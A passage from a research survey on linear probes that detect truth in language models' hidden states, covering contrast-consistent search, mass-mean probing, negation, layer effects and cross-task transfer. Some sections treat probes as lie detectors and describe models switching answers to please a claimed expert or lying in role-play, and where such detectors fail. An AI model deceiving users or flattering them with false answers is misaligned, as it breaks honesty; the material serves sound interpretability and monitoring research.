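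Farquhar and colleagues began with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, the probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level expected by chance. Many of the contrast-consistent probes identified the added word perfectly, but others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not.

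They next replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on reviews, and included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions behaved similarly, but only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the text, not a representation of her opinion.

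In a subtler version, the prompt included worked examples of Alice's answers but not her view of the text in question. In the examples, she named the topics of texts correctly, except that she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes did well on the other topics, so they hadn't simply failed. Two simpler methods, which cluster the states without the consistency loss, mostly gave the right topic even for companies.

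One of those simpler methods had already cast doubt on how much the loss contributes. It takes the difference between the two hidden states in each contrast pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Burns and colleagues reported that it scored 70.1%, only about a point below their full method, so most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the averaging step removes the most prominent difference within each pair, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge.

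Logistic regression with labels still worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the information about truth was present. Their plots of the hidden states also showed the reviews forming groups by sentiment within the groups for Alice's opinion. The difficulty was picking out the right feature without labels. This difficulty may well persist, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict web text, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Later researchers have kept using contrast pairs but have mostly gone back to labels.

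### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, instead tried to remove distractions from the data by writing simple, uncontroversial sentences from fixed templates. Some sentences place a large city in a country, some translate a Spanish word, and others compare two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They added versions with "not" and versions that join two statements with "and" or "or". They also tested on three messier datasets from other researchers, including Azaria and Mitchell's sentences about companies.

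For the city sentences, Marks and Tegmark drew each false country with a probability equal to that country's share of the true sentences. If they had chosen the false countries uniformly at random, sentences ending in "China" would have been true unusually often, because China has many large cities. A probe could then have scored well by recognising the word.

"The Geometry of Truth" (Marks and Tegmark) studied the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. It first plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most, which can be found without the true/false labels. In the two larger models, the true and false sentences in each of the curated datasets formed visibly separate groups. In the smallest model, some sentences grouped instead by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

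Then they fitted probes with labels. Their preferred method, which they call mass-mean probing, is very simple. It takes the average hidden state of the true sentences, $\mu^+$, and the average for the false ones, $\mu^-$, and uses the difference as the truth direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is a hidden state after subtracting the overall average. To see how this can differ from logistic regression, suppose that hidden states contain only two numbers. Truth contributes $(2, 0)$ and falsehood $(-2, 0)$. The fame of the city also leaves a trace: a famous city adds $(1, 1)$ and an obscure one subtracts it.

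| | Famous city | Obscure city | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| False | (−1, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−2, 0) |

The difference between the averages is $\theta = (4, 0)$, which points exactly along the truth direction. It gives the true sentences scores of 12 and 4 and the false ones −4 and −12, so a threshold of zero sorts them all correctly. When two groups can be separated perfectly, logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest gap between them. Here that boundary corresponds to the direction $(1, -1)$, which gives both true sentences a score of 2 and both false ones −2. This direction also sorts every sentence correctly, but it is 45 degrees away from the truth direction because it tilts to cancel the effect of fame.

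The tilt helps in classifying more sentences of the same kind, and Marks and Tegmark include a similar correction when they test on the dataset they trained on. But the tilt is a drawback when changing a hidden state. Adding $(4, 0)$ to the false sentence about a famous city turns $(-1, 1)$ into $(3, 1)$, the state for a true sentence about a famous city. The equivalent step along the tilted direction is $(2, -2)$, which gives $(1, -1)$, the state for a true sentence about an obscure city. The same step moves the false sentence about an obscure city to $(-1, -3)$, where no sentence lies.

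In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly labelled more than 95% of the sentences about Spanish translations as true or false, with each of the three fitting methods Marks and Tegmark used. The two sets of sentences share almost no words, so a common topic or template can't explain the transfer. Probes generalised better in larger models, though the directions for different datasets weren't always aligned.

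Later probes have built on this work. Keller and Eisenmann describe one by Bürger and colleagues that reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous statements at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, with some extra processing. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) identify three flawed assumptions in earlier methods and propose a probe with more than two classes.

### Truth and plausibility

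A truth probe might be tracking plausibility instead of truth. Azaria and Mitchell offered some evidence against this. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is shorter, yet their classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.62. But this was one of a few hand-picked examples. The flat Earth is also a famous mistake, and a model's training text may often include corrections of it.

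Marks and Tegmark tested more systematically how closely truth follows plausibility. The correlation between a sentence's truth and the log of the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.85 for sentences about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations (1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal). Adding "not" reversed the relation, with correlations of −0.63 for city sentences and −0.89 for translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked plausibility would therefore misclassify most of the negated sentences.

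They also trained a probe to detect how probable text is, using 10,000 passages written by LLaMA-13B. The passages made no factual claims, and each ended with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The probe did well on the Spanish translations, where probable sentences are usually true, but worse than chance on datasets where probable sentences are usually false. Probes trained on city sentences with and without "not" generalised better to negated translations than probes trained without negations. The hidden states must therefore contain something relevant to truth besides how probable the text is.

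This control separates truth from the probability of a string of words, but not from what people commonly believe. Most people who know the cities would agree with every true sentence in the curated datasets and reject every false one. Even in a sentence with "not", they would accept the true wording although it is less probable. Marks and Tegmark say that they can't distinguish truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

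### Moving a hidden state from false to true

A later layer could still erase the separation by mapping every state to the same point, as Walker, Humayun and colleagues point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026). Marks and Tegmark changed the hidden states to test whether the separation affects the output.

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the hidden states that carry information about whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied hidden states from that run into the original, one at a time. States in three places moved the model's verdict towards "TRUE": at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They took the states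 at the end of the statement to store information about the whole statement.

They shifted the states in that third group along a truth direction while the model judged Spanish translations. They measured the effect by the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE":

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{gap for shifted false statements} - \text{gap for false statements}}{\text{gap for true statements} - \text{gap for false statements}}$$

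If the gap averaged 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the shift raised the gap for false ones to 0.56, the effect would be 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. The table gives the effects of directions from city sentences (with and without "not") and from the passages with probable and improbable endings.

| Source of direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
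|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sentences | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City sentences | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Probable endings | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Probable endings | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A direction derived only from sentences about cities nearly reversed the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary. The difference of averages usually had the larger effect, as the two-number example would suggest, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well.

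The direction for probable endings came from text without any factual claims, but in the 13B model it still had 0.70 of the full effect on false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability are so strongly correlated in the Spanish translations, but they don't settle the question. The translations were a poor choice for this test, since that correlation is the highest among the four datasets for which they report one. Shifting the states for negated translations would have been more informative, because true statements there are not generally the more probable ones. The experiment is also limited to prompts that ask for a verdict, and a model may do something quite different when it writes freely.

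### Controls a sceptic should ask for

Some of a probe's success may come from the probe itself rather than from what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), devised the random-label check, which they call a control task, for probes that label single words, as nouns or verbs for example. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be in class 7. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising words. A probe that scored 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones would have a selectivity (the difference between the two) of only five points, and its 97% would be weak evidence that the model represents the real labels. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small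 neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a reason to prefer them to Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

The idea doesn't transfer neatly to truth. Each statement usually appears only once, so no probe can predict a random label for a new statement, and the control score is 50% by construction. Azaria and Mitchell shuffled their labels, and accuracy on the training sentences fell from 86.4% to 62.5%. They take this as evidence that their classifier couldn't simply memorise, though its success on unseen topics is better evidence of this. A more demanding control would give each country a random label and check whether a probe could apply those labels to new cities. If it could, a high score on truth might come from recognising countries, a possibility that Marks and Tegmark ruled out through their choice of false sentences.

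Text-only baselines are more useful here. The experimenter trains a classifier on the words of the sentences, without access to the language model, and checks whether the probe does better. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explicitly requires that a probe beat both a word-count classifier and always guessing the more common label before it counts as evidence of information inside the model.

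Some probes with impressive results do no better than word counts. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations but not from their stated grades* (2026) examined whether hidden states encode how good the evidence for a medical claim is. They seemed to, but a classifier that only counted words scored 78.9, higher than the hidden states of any of the 22 models. Adding the hidden states to the word counts didn't improve the result for any model.

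Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The paper revisits four influential studies of language models, including one on truth, using a floor computed from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. For Marks and Tegmark's probes, the best evidence against such an explanation is that they transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations. A word-count classifier trained only on the comparisons would have seen almost none of the words in the translations.

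Word counts can't rule out every rival explanation, however, because they don't measure whether people commonly believe a sentence or whether a character in the prompt would accept it. Ruling those out requires sentences whose truth differs from what people or the character believe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially when comparing right and wrong answers from the same character. The researchers call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with such properties.

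### Familiar facts and the rest

Language models do separate true from false statements internally, at least for short sentences about familiar facts. The separation appears on topics that the probes never saw, and neither wording alone nor the probability of the text explains it. It also appears in OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2, which are base models, so post-training can't be the cause. Training on text alone can therefore produce this difference, and anyone who defends the argument from the training objective has to accept that.

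They can still say that the difference follows what people generally accept. The decisive cases would be popular misconceptions, and Marks and Tegmark left those out on purpose, because they wanted sentences whose truth the models were very likely to recognise. On sentences like theirs, a record of common opinion and a record of the truth would be the same. (Even a record of common opinion would be useful to someone building a detector, though it would miss the errors that most people share.)

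True and false statements may also separate less clearly when the facts are rare. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached 92% accuracy on cities with LLaMA2 but only 69% on chemical elements. They suspect that the training text contains less about elements, but they didn't measure how often each fact appeared. If they are right, the result fits the argument for a partial signal, which predicts that the separation weakens as facts become less familiar.

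## Whether one direction serves every kind of statement

Marks and Tegmark's probes carried over from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, so the internal difference between true and false isn't limited to one topic. The model could still have several local truth directions, such as one for claims about cities and another for sums, with some overlap between them. A probe used as a detector should work on kinds of statement that nobody has labelled if the model has one general truth direction, but it will fail on new kinds if the model has only local ones. Its scores may show no drop in confidence when it fails.

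Researchers test this by fitting a probe on one kind of statement and trying it on another, or by fitting a probe on each kind and comparing the two directions. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

### Probes that fail on negated sentences

The dispute began when Levinstein and Herrmann's version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did badly on sentences with "not". The table gives its accuracy in percent at three of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers.

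| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

For the "more training" columns, they added the affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with negated sentences from the other topic. The classifier still did poorly, and they concluded that it had probably found something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. An accuracy of 37% is also worse than guessing, so the classifier's signal tended to reverse on negated facts rather than disappear.

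Contrast-consistent search, the method that needs no labels, had an accuracy between 50% and 57% on sentences paired with their negations. At the last layer, its probes gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect the negation, even though the method subtracts averages to prevent this.

### A second direction that flips with "not"

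Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation. They studied six topics at layer 12 of the post-trained LLaMA3-8B and approximated the hidden state for a sentence by

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state for sentences with the same topic and form. The label $\tau$ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

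A probe fitted only on affirmative sentences can't tell the two directions apart, because $p$ is always +1 in its training data. The difference between its two averages lies along $t_G + t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, this probe gives a sentence the score

$$\tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

Four sentences show what follows, taking $t_G$ to have length 1.

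| Sentence | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Score if $t_P$ has length 1 | Score if $t_P$ has length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1.25 |

The probe sorts the affirmative sentences correctly in both cases. When the directions have equal length, it can't separate true negated sentences from false ones, and when $t_P$ is longer, it scores the false ones above the true ones. This reversal would explain below-chance accuracies like those Levinstein and Herrmann found. A probe along $t_G$ alone gives every true sentence a score of 1 and every false one −1.

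The evidence for two directions is fairly good. Bürger and colleagues averaged the states for each topic's true and false sentences and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. The top two accounted for over 60% of the variation and roughly matched $t_G$ and $t_P$, with cosines of 0.87 and 0.93. Adding sentences with "and" and "or" did not reveal a sizeable third direction. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and the LLaMA3-8B base model.

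The detector uses $t_G$ and adjusts its threshold for negated sentences. On topics left out of training, logistic regression fitted on the same mix of affirmative and negated sentences did as well, so including negations in the training data was enough. The detector had more of an advantage on new forms of statement. It scored 75% against 70% for logistic regression on sentences with "and" or "or", and 95% against 79% on 104 clear lies and truthful replies that the model wrote in role-plays.

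### The picture changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues worked mainly at one layer. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of four post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from Llama and two from Gemma. Most of their detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

In that model, a probe fitted on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onward at separating true from false held-out sentences of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, it nearly always scored false negated sentences above true ones, with an AUROC close to zero. By the middle layers, it ranked the negated sentences correctly.

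The relative importance of the two directions reversed over the same layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues chose, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional picture describes one stage of the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

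The early probes' results fit $\tau p$, the product of truth and polarity, which is +1 whenever the city and country belong together, with or without a "not". Bürger and colleagues describe these probes as picking up mainly sentence polarity, but that can't be quite right, since polarity alone wouldn't separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan". Plausibly, the early layers register that Paris goes with France, and "not" takes effect a few layers later. Number comparisons fit this reading, because fifty-one and sixty-two don't habitually go together, and Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons separate only along the general truth direction, $t_G$.

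The account alone doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they found reversals even though they used some of their model's last layers. The choice of model may partly explain the reversals. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level.

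| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and post-trained | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, post-trained | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They may be right, but they chose a single layer for each model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12 or 13, where Poulis and colleagues saw the two directions change places, so a later layer might have given a better result.

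They also ran a check that Belinkov recommends, which is to test the probes on a model with random weights. On sentences about animals, four kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 on the trained model. The separation therefore comes from the model's training and not from the probes.

### Statements that take several steps to check

Judging whether "Paris is not in Japan" is true takes one fact and one negation. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks that take progressively more work. The last column shows the share of total variation in the hidden states at layer 25 that lies along each task's own truth direction.

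| Task | What it takes | Example | Share along truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| F1 | a fact and a negation | Paris is not in Japan | 13.6% |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| F3 | a count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Lyon | 3.3% |
| F4 | a count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Rome, Munich, Oslo, Lima, Bonn | 1.1% |
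| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | 1.1% |
| A1 | one operation | 12 × 3 = 36 | 1.0% |
| A2 | two operations | (9 + 3) × 6 = 72 | 0.7% |
| A3 | three operations | (20 + 15) / (9 − 2) = 5 | 0.5% |

Probes fitted and tested on the same task were nearly perfect for F0 to F3 by the early or middle layers. For arithmetic and the longer counts, true and false statements became separable only in much later layers. At layer 12, the A1 probe's AUROC was only about 0.65. The model can solve F3 by checking two cities separately, although it looks like a counting task, and F3's results resembled F2's. With three cities on the list, performance fell almost as far as with five, so the difficulty seems to start as soon as the model has to count.

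Transfer weakened in the same way. At layer 25, the F0 probe worked well on F1 and F2 but poorly on F4 and F5. Training on a harder task didn't solve the problem. The F3 probe's AUROC on F4 was 0.57, although a probe fitted on F4 itself reached 0.82. In arithmetic, the A1 probe did much worse on A2 and worse still on A3, and the A2 probe stayed below 0.65 on A3. All four models showed the same limit on harder tasks.

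One result, however, suggests that a single direction can work for different kinds of statement. The A1 probe, fitted only on equations like 12 × 3 = 36, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of sentence about cities. An equation and a sentence about Paris seem to have nothing in common except that both can be true or false.

The failures on harder tasks are less clear evidence for local directions than they may seem. A hidden state can't mark a count as false if the model hasn't worked out the count, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check how well the models answered such questions. They point out that the probe trained on F4 reached 0.82, so the hidden states held at least some information about the truth of F4 statements that the F3 probe missed. But the harder statements are also longer, and the probes read only the final token.

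### Telling the model to judge

Most probing studies give a model only a sentence. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the sentence and "Answer:" after it. For the simple facts, the truth directions found with this added text were almost at right angles to those found without it. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions.

The instruction helped some probes transfer to other tasks. The average AUROC of the A1 probe on the simple city sentences rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the A2 probe, which had done poorly on them, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, the instruction mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to the simple facts. Transfer to the harder factual tasks stayed low under every instruction.

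The controls help explain the change. Replacing the instruction with unrelated words, or with a request to read the sentence, changed the direction less and didn't improve transfer in the same way. Keeping the instruction but removing "Answer:" left the direction close to the original. The effect seems to depend on both a question and a place to answer it. At "Answer:", the model is about to write its verdict, so the probe may be detecting the coming "yes" or "no", while the ordinary probe detects a state at the end of the statement. If so, the right angle between the two directions is less surprising, because they come from different stages of processing.

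### Saying the same thing differently

A direction that separates true from false statements in general should also do so when their wording changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or machine-translating them into French or Spanish. They tested ten models from four families on four datasets.

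They also refitted their probes on each altered version. A probe that fails on new wording may only have the wrong direction for that wording, but if a newly fitted probe fails too, the model's internal states separate true and false statements less clearly. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the text had become. Perplexity is $2^L$ when the average loss $L$ is in bits, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

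For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, all three kinds of score started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but AUROC fell as perplexity rose. It fell more steeply for P(True), the model's own true-or-false judgement, than for the probes. The separation between true and false statements shrank about as fast for statements based on questions the model had answered correctly as for the rest.

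Familiarity alone doesn't explain the results, since translation hardly changed the perplexity yet harmed the separation more than the other changes did. Negation did no harm, which means that negated sentences contain the truth signal and that Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers used the wrong direction to detect it. Larger models weren't clearly more robust, as the probes' scores fell fastest in Llama-3.1-70B and slowest in the much smaller Gemma-3 4B. Some of the decline may come from the changes themselves, because a typing error in a name can make a statement unreadable and machine translation can alter its meaning.

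### Transfer between tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the widest claim for local directions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, though they studied whether answers were correct, not whether statements were true. Working mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, they fitted probes to predict answer correctness on seven datasets: three of trivia-style questions, one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of maths. Probes carried over among the trivia sets but mostly failed elsewhere. A probe fitted on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one fitted on that dataset, and neither combining the six separate directions nor using a more complicated probe made up the difference.

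"Orthogonal" in the title is a little strong. Most of the cosines were below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional hidden-state space would nearly always have a cosine within 0.06 of zero. In some later results, the directions are closer to a right angle. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for three question sets in five models and found no cosine above 0.31.

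Low cosines can mislead in any case. Suppose that one probe has the weights (1, 5) and another has (1, −5), and that the second number in the hidden state hardly ever changes. The cosine is −0.92, but the two probes rank every sentence almost identically. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore use

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

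where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ records how the numbers in the test states vary together. This predicted how well probes carried over almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 (where 1 is perfect), against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The result is less striking than it sounds, because the formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B sorts the test sentences well and probe A's scores closely follow B's, then A must sort them well too. The criticism of the ordinary cosine still holds, but it doesn't touch the failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

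Probes generalise better when they are trained on more varied data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted linear probes on more than 40 datasets. As Ying and colleagues summarise the results, probes fitted on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, while those fitted on the whole collection generalised robustly. Liu and colleagues report that their probes beat the better of two methods based on the model's own output by an average of 5.1 percentage points on new tasks. The gain is modest, and they say only that a universal direction "may indeed exist".

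Bao and colleagues had a more encouraging result with much simpler training data. They fitted probes on plain factual statements and used them on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55% of the answers were right, compared with 64% of the answers that one probe accepted, which made up 80% of the total. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the probes fitted on plain statements generally ranked answers better than probes fitted on MMLU itself. Including incorrect worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

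### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues looked for both general and local directions in the same model. They wrote or collected statements of five types: true by definition, true of the world, true by logic, true within a work of fiction, and, for ethics, descriptions of acceptable or unacceptable behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe fitted on any one type worked well on the other four. Statements about fiction and statements about the world share little subject matter, so this is good evidence that an internal difference between true and false statements can be fairly general.

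They then tested two kinds of lie. For the first, they asked the model science questions, then asked again after adding a user who claimed to be an expert and favoured a particular answer. They counted an answer as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. Probes fitted on the five types had AUROCs of about 0.6 or less on these lies, compared with about 0.74 in the base models, so post-training seems to move this kind of lie further from ordinary falsehood.

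For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and gave it true and false statements, counting the *true* ones as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe for literal truth should rank these statements almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while a probe for following the instruction should score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither well.

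A probe fitted on everything at once did well on everything, and Ying and colleagues take this to confirm that general directions exist. It doesn't quite do so. Suppose truth about cities lies along the first of three numbers and truth about sums along the second:

| | Hidden state | Score along (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True, cities | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| False, cities | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| True, sums | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
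| False, sums | (0, −1, 0) | −1 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) sorts all four correctly, although the two topics share no marker of truth. It would be useless for a third topic whose truth was marked by the third number. A probe fitted on several topics together can therefore be a sum of topic-specific markers. Azizian and colleagues found something similar. A probe fitted on all seven of their datasets came close to matching the seven separate probes, and so did a sum of the separate probes' weights. The dishonest-person data make it even harder to call the joint direction "truth", because the probe has to score a true statement as a lie in that setting and as true elsewhere.

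Ying and colleagues consider this explanation themselves. They found directions that worked on every domain and, after removing those, others that worked on only one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shifting the model's internal states along most of the specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while shifting them along the general direction slightly weakened it. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. However, the general direction was also based on data about agreeing with users, which the factual questions didn't test.

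### A sentence about its own probe

All of this evidence concerns particular models and datasets. Abel Jansma offers a proof that would cover every model. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, adapts an argument by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. Take any probe that labels sentences TRUE or FALSE, and give it this sentence:

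> D: The probe labels this sentence FALSE.

Let D be the sentence "The probe labels D FALSE." If the probe labels D TRUE, then D is false, and if it labels D FALSE, then D is true, so the label is wrong either way. No probe can correctly label every sentence in a language that can describe the probe, and English can describe any probe.

A probe that gives scores between 0 and 1 could consistently score "This sentence is not true" at $1/2$, the solution of $x = 1 - x$. But no score is consistent for Jansma's example, "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5". A score below 0.5 would make it true, so it should have scored high, and a score of 0.5 or more would make it false, so it should have scored low. Forbidding such sentences would avoid the contradiction, but they are well-formed English.

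The proof is sound, but it rules out little beyond a perfect probe. D isn't a paradox for any actual probe, which simply mislabels it. A second probe could label D correctly, because D is about the first one. The argument also doesn't use any facts about hidden states. It applies equally to a fact-checker who has to mark the sentence "The fact-checker will mark this sentence false", and that doesn't show that fact-checkers can't judge ordinary sentences, such as one about where Paris is. Despite the title, the argument isn't specific to directions, because it also rules out a perfect nonlinear probe.

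Jansma demonstrates the limit with a probe he fitted on 120 sentences using Qwen3.5-4B. It labelled 94% of 36 new sentences correctly. Its scores on sentences like D varied widely, but it correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", which also refers to itself. He calls the experiment a toy example and grants that probes work surprisingly well in simple cases. A probe that failed only on sentences about its own output would still be an excellent detector.

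### What would show a general direction

A convincing experiment would hold out a whole kind of statement, not just a topic. The experimenter would fit a probe and its threshold on many other kinds, apply both unchanged to the held-out kind, and repeat this with each kind in turn. If one direction serves every kind, the probe should be nearly as accurate as one fitted on the held-out kind itself. The statements should include negations and popular misconceptions, to distinguish truth from word association and common opinion. They should also be limited to statements the model judges correctly when asked, since otherwise a failure might only reflect gaps in the model's information.

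By this standard, the case for a single direction is good for short statements of fact in capable models. A probe fitted on one-step sums also works on statements about cities, and a probe fitted on any one of Ying and colleagues' five types of statement works on the other four. The case is weak for statements that require counting and for answers that a model changes to please a user.

Such an experiment should also delete the direction found on the other kinds and then fit a new probe on the kind left out. If that direction is only a sum of local marks, true and false sentences of the left-out kind should remain as separable as before, but if it is a shared mark, they should become harder to separate. Bürger and colleagues did something similar when they removed $t_G$ and $t_P$. City sentences could still be separated, but a new direction fitted on affirmative and negated sentences no longer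 worked on other kinds. This suggests that there is a shared mark as well as local ones. They ran the test at layer 12, where $t_P$ is still strong, so it is worth repeating a few layers later.

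## Whether a model's states mark its own wrong answers

Experimenters supplied nearly all the statements used in the experiments on truth directions. Errors in sentences the model wrote itself are harder to detect. A model that reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can compare Sydney with Canberra if it has stored the correct capital. But a model that writes this sentence itself may do so because it couldn't recall Canberra, and then it may have nothing to compare its answer with.

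The results are also harder to interpret. An experimenter can write one true and one false sentence about every city, but a model's own errors are concentrated in certain questions, which tend to be difficult, concern obscure subjects, or get a different answer on each attempt. A probe could therefore predict errors fairly well by detecting difficulty, unfamiliarity or inconsistency. Any of these would count against the answer reading, since the state would vary with correctness. But only a mark of error itself would identify a confident mistake on an easy question about a famous subject.

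### Reading the state at the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. They labelled each answer right or wrong, left out refusals, and fitted linear probes to predict the label from the model's internal state. They took that state at the words that decide whether the response is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier probes had usually used the last token of the question or of the whole response.

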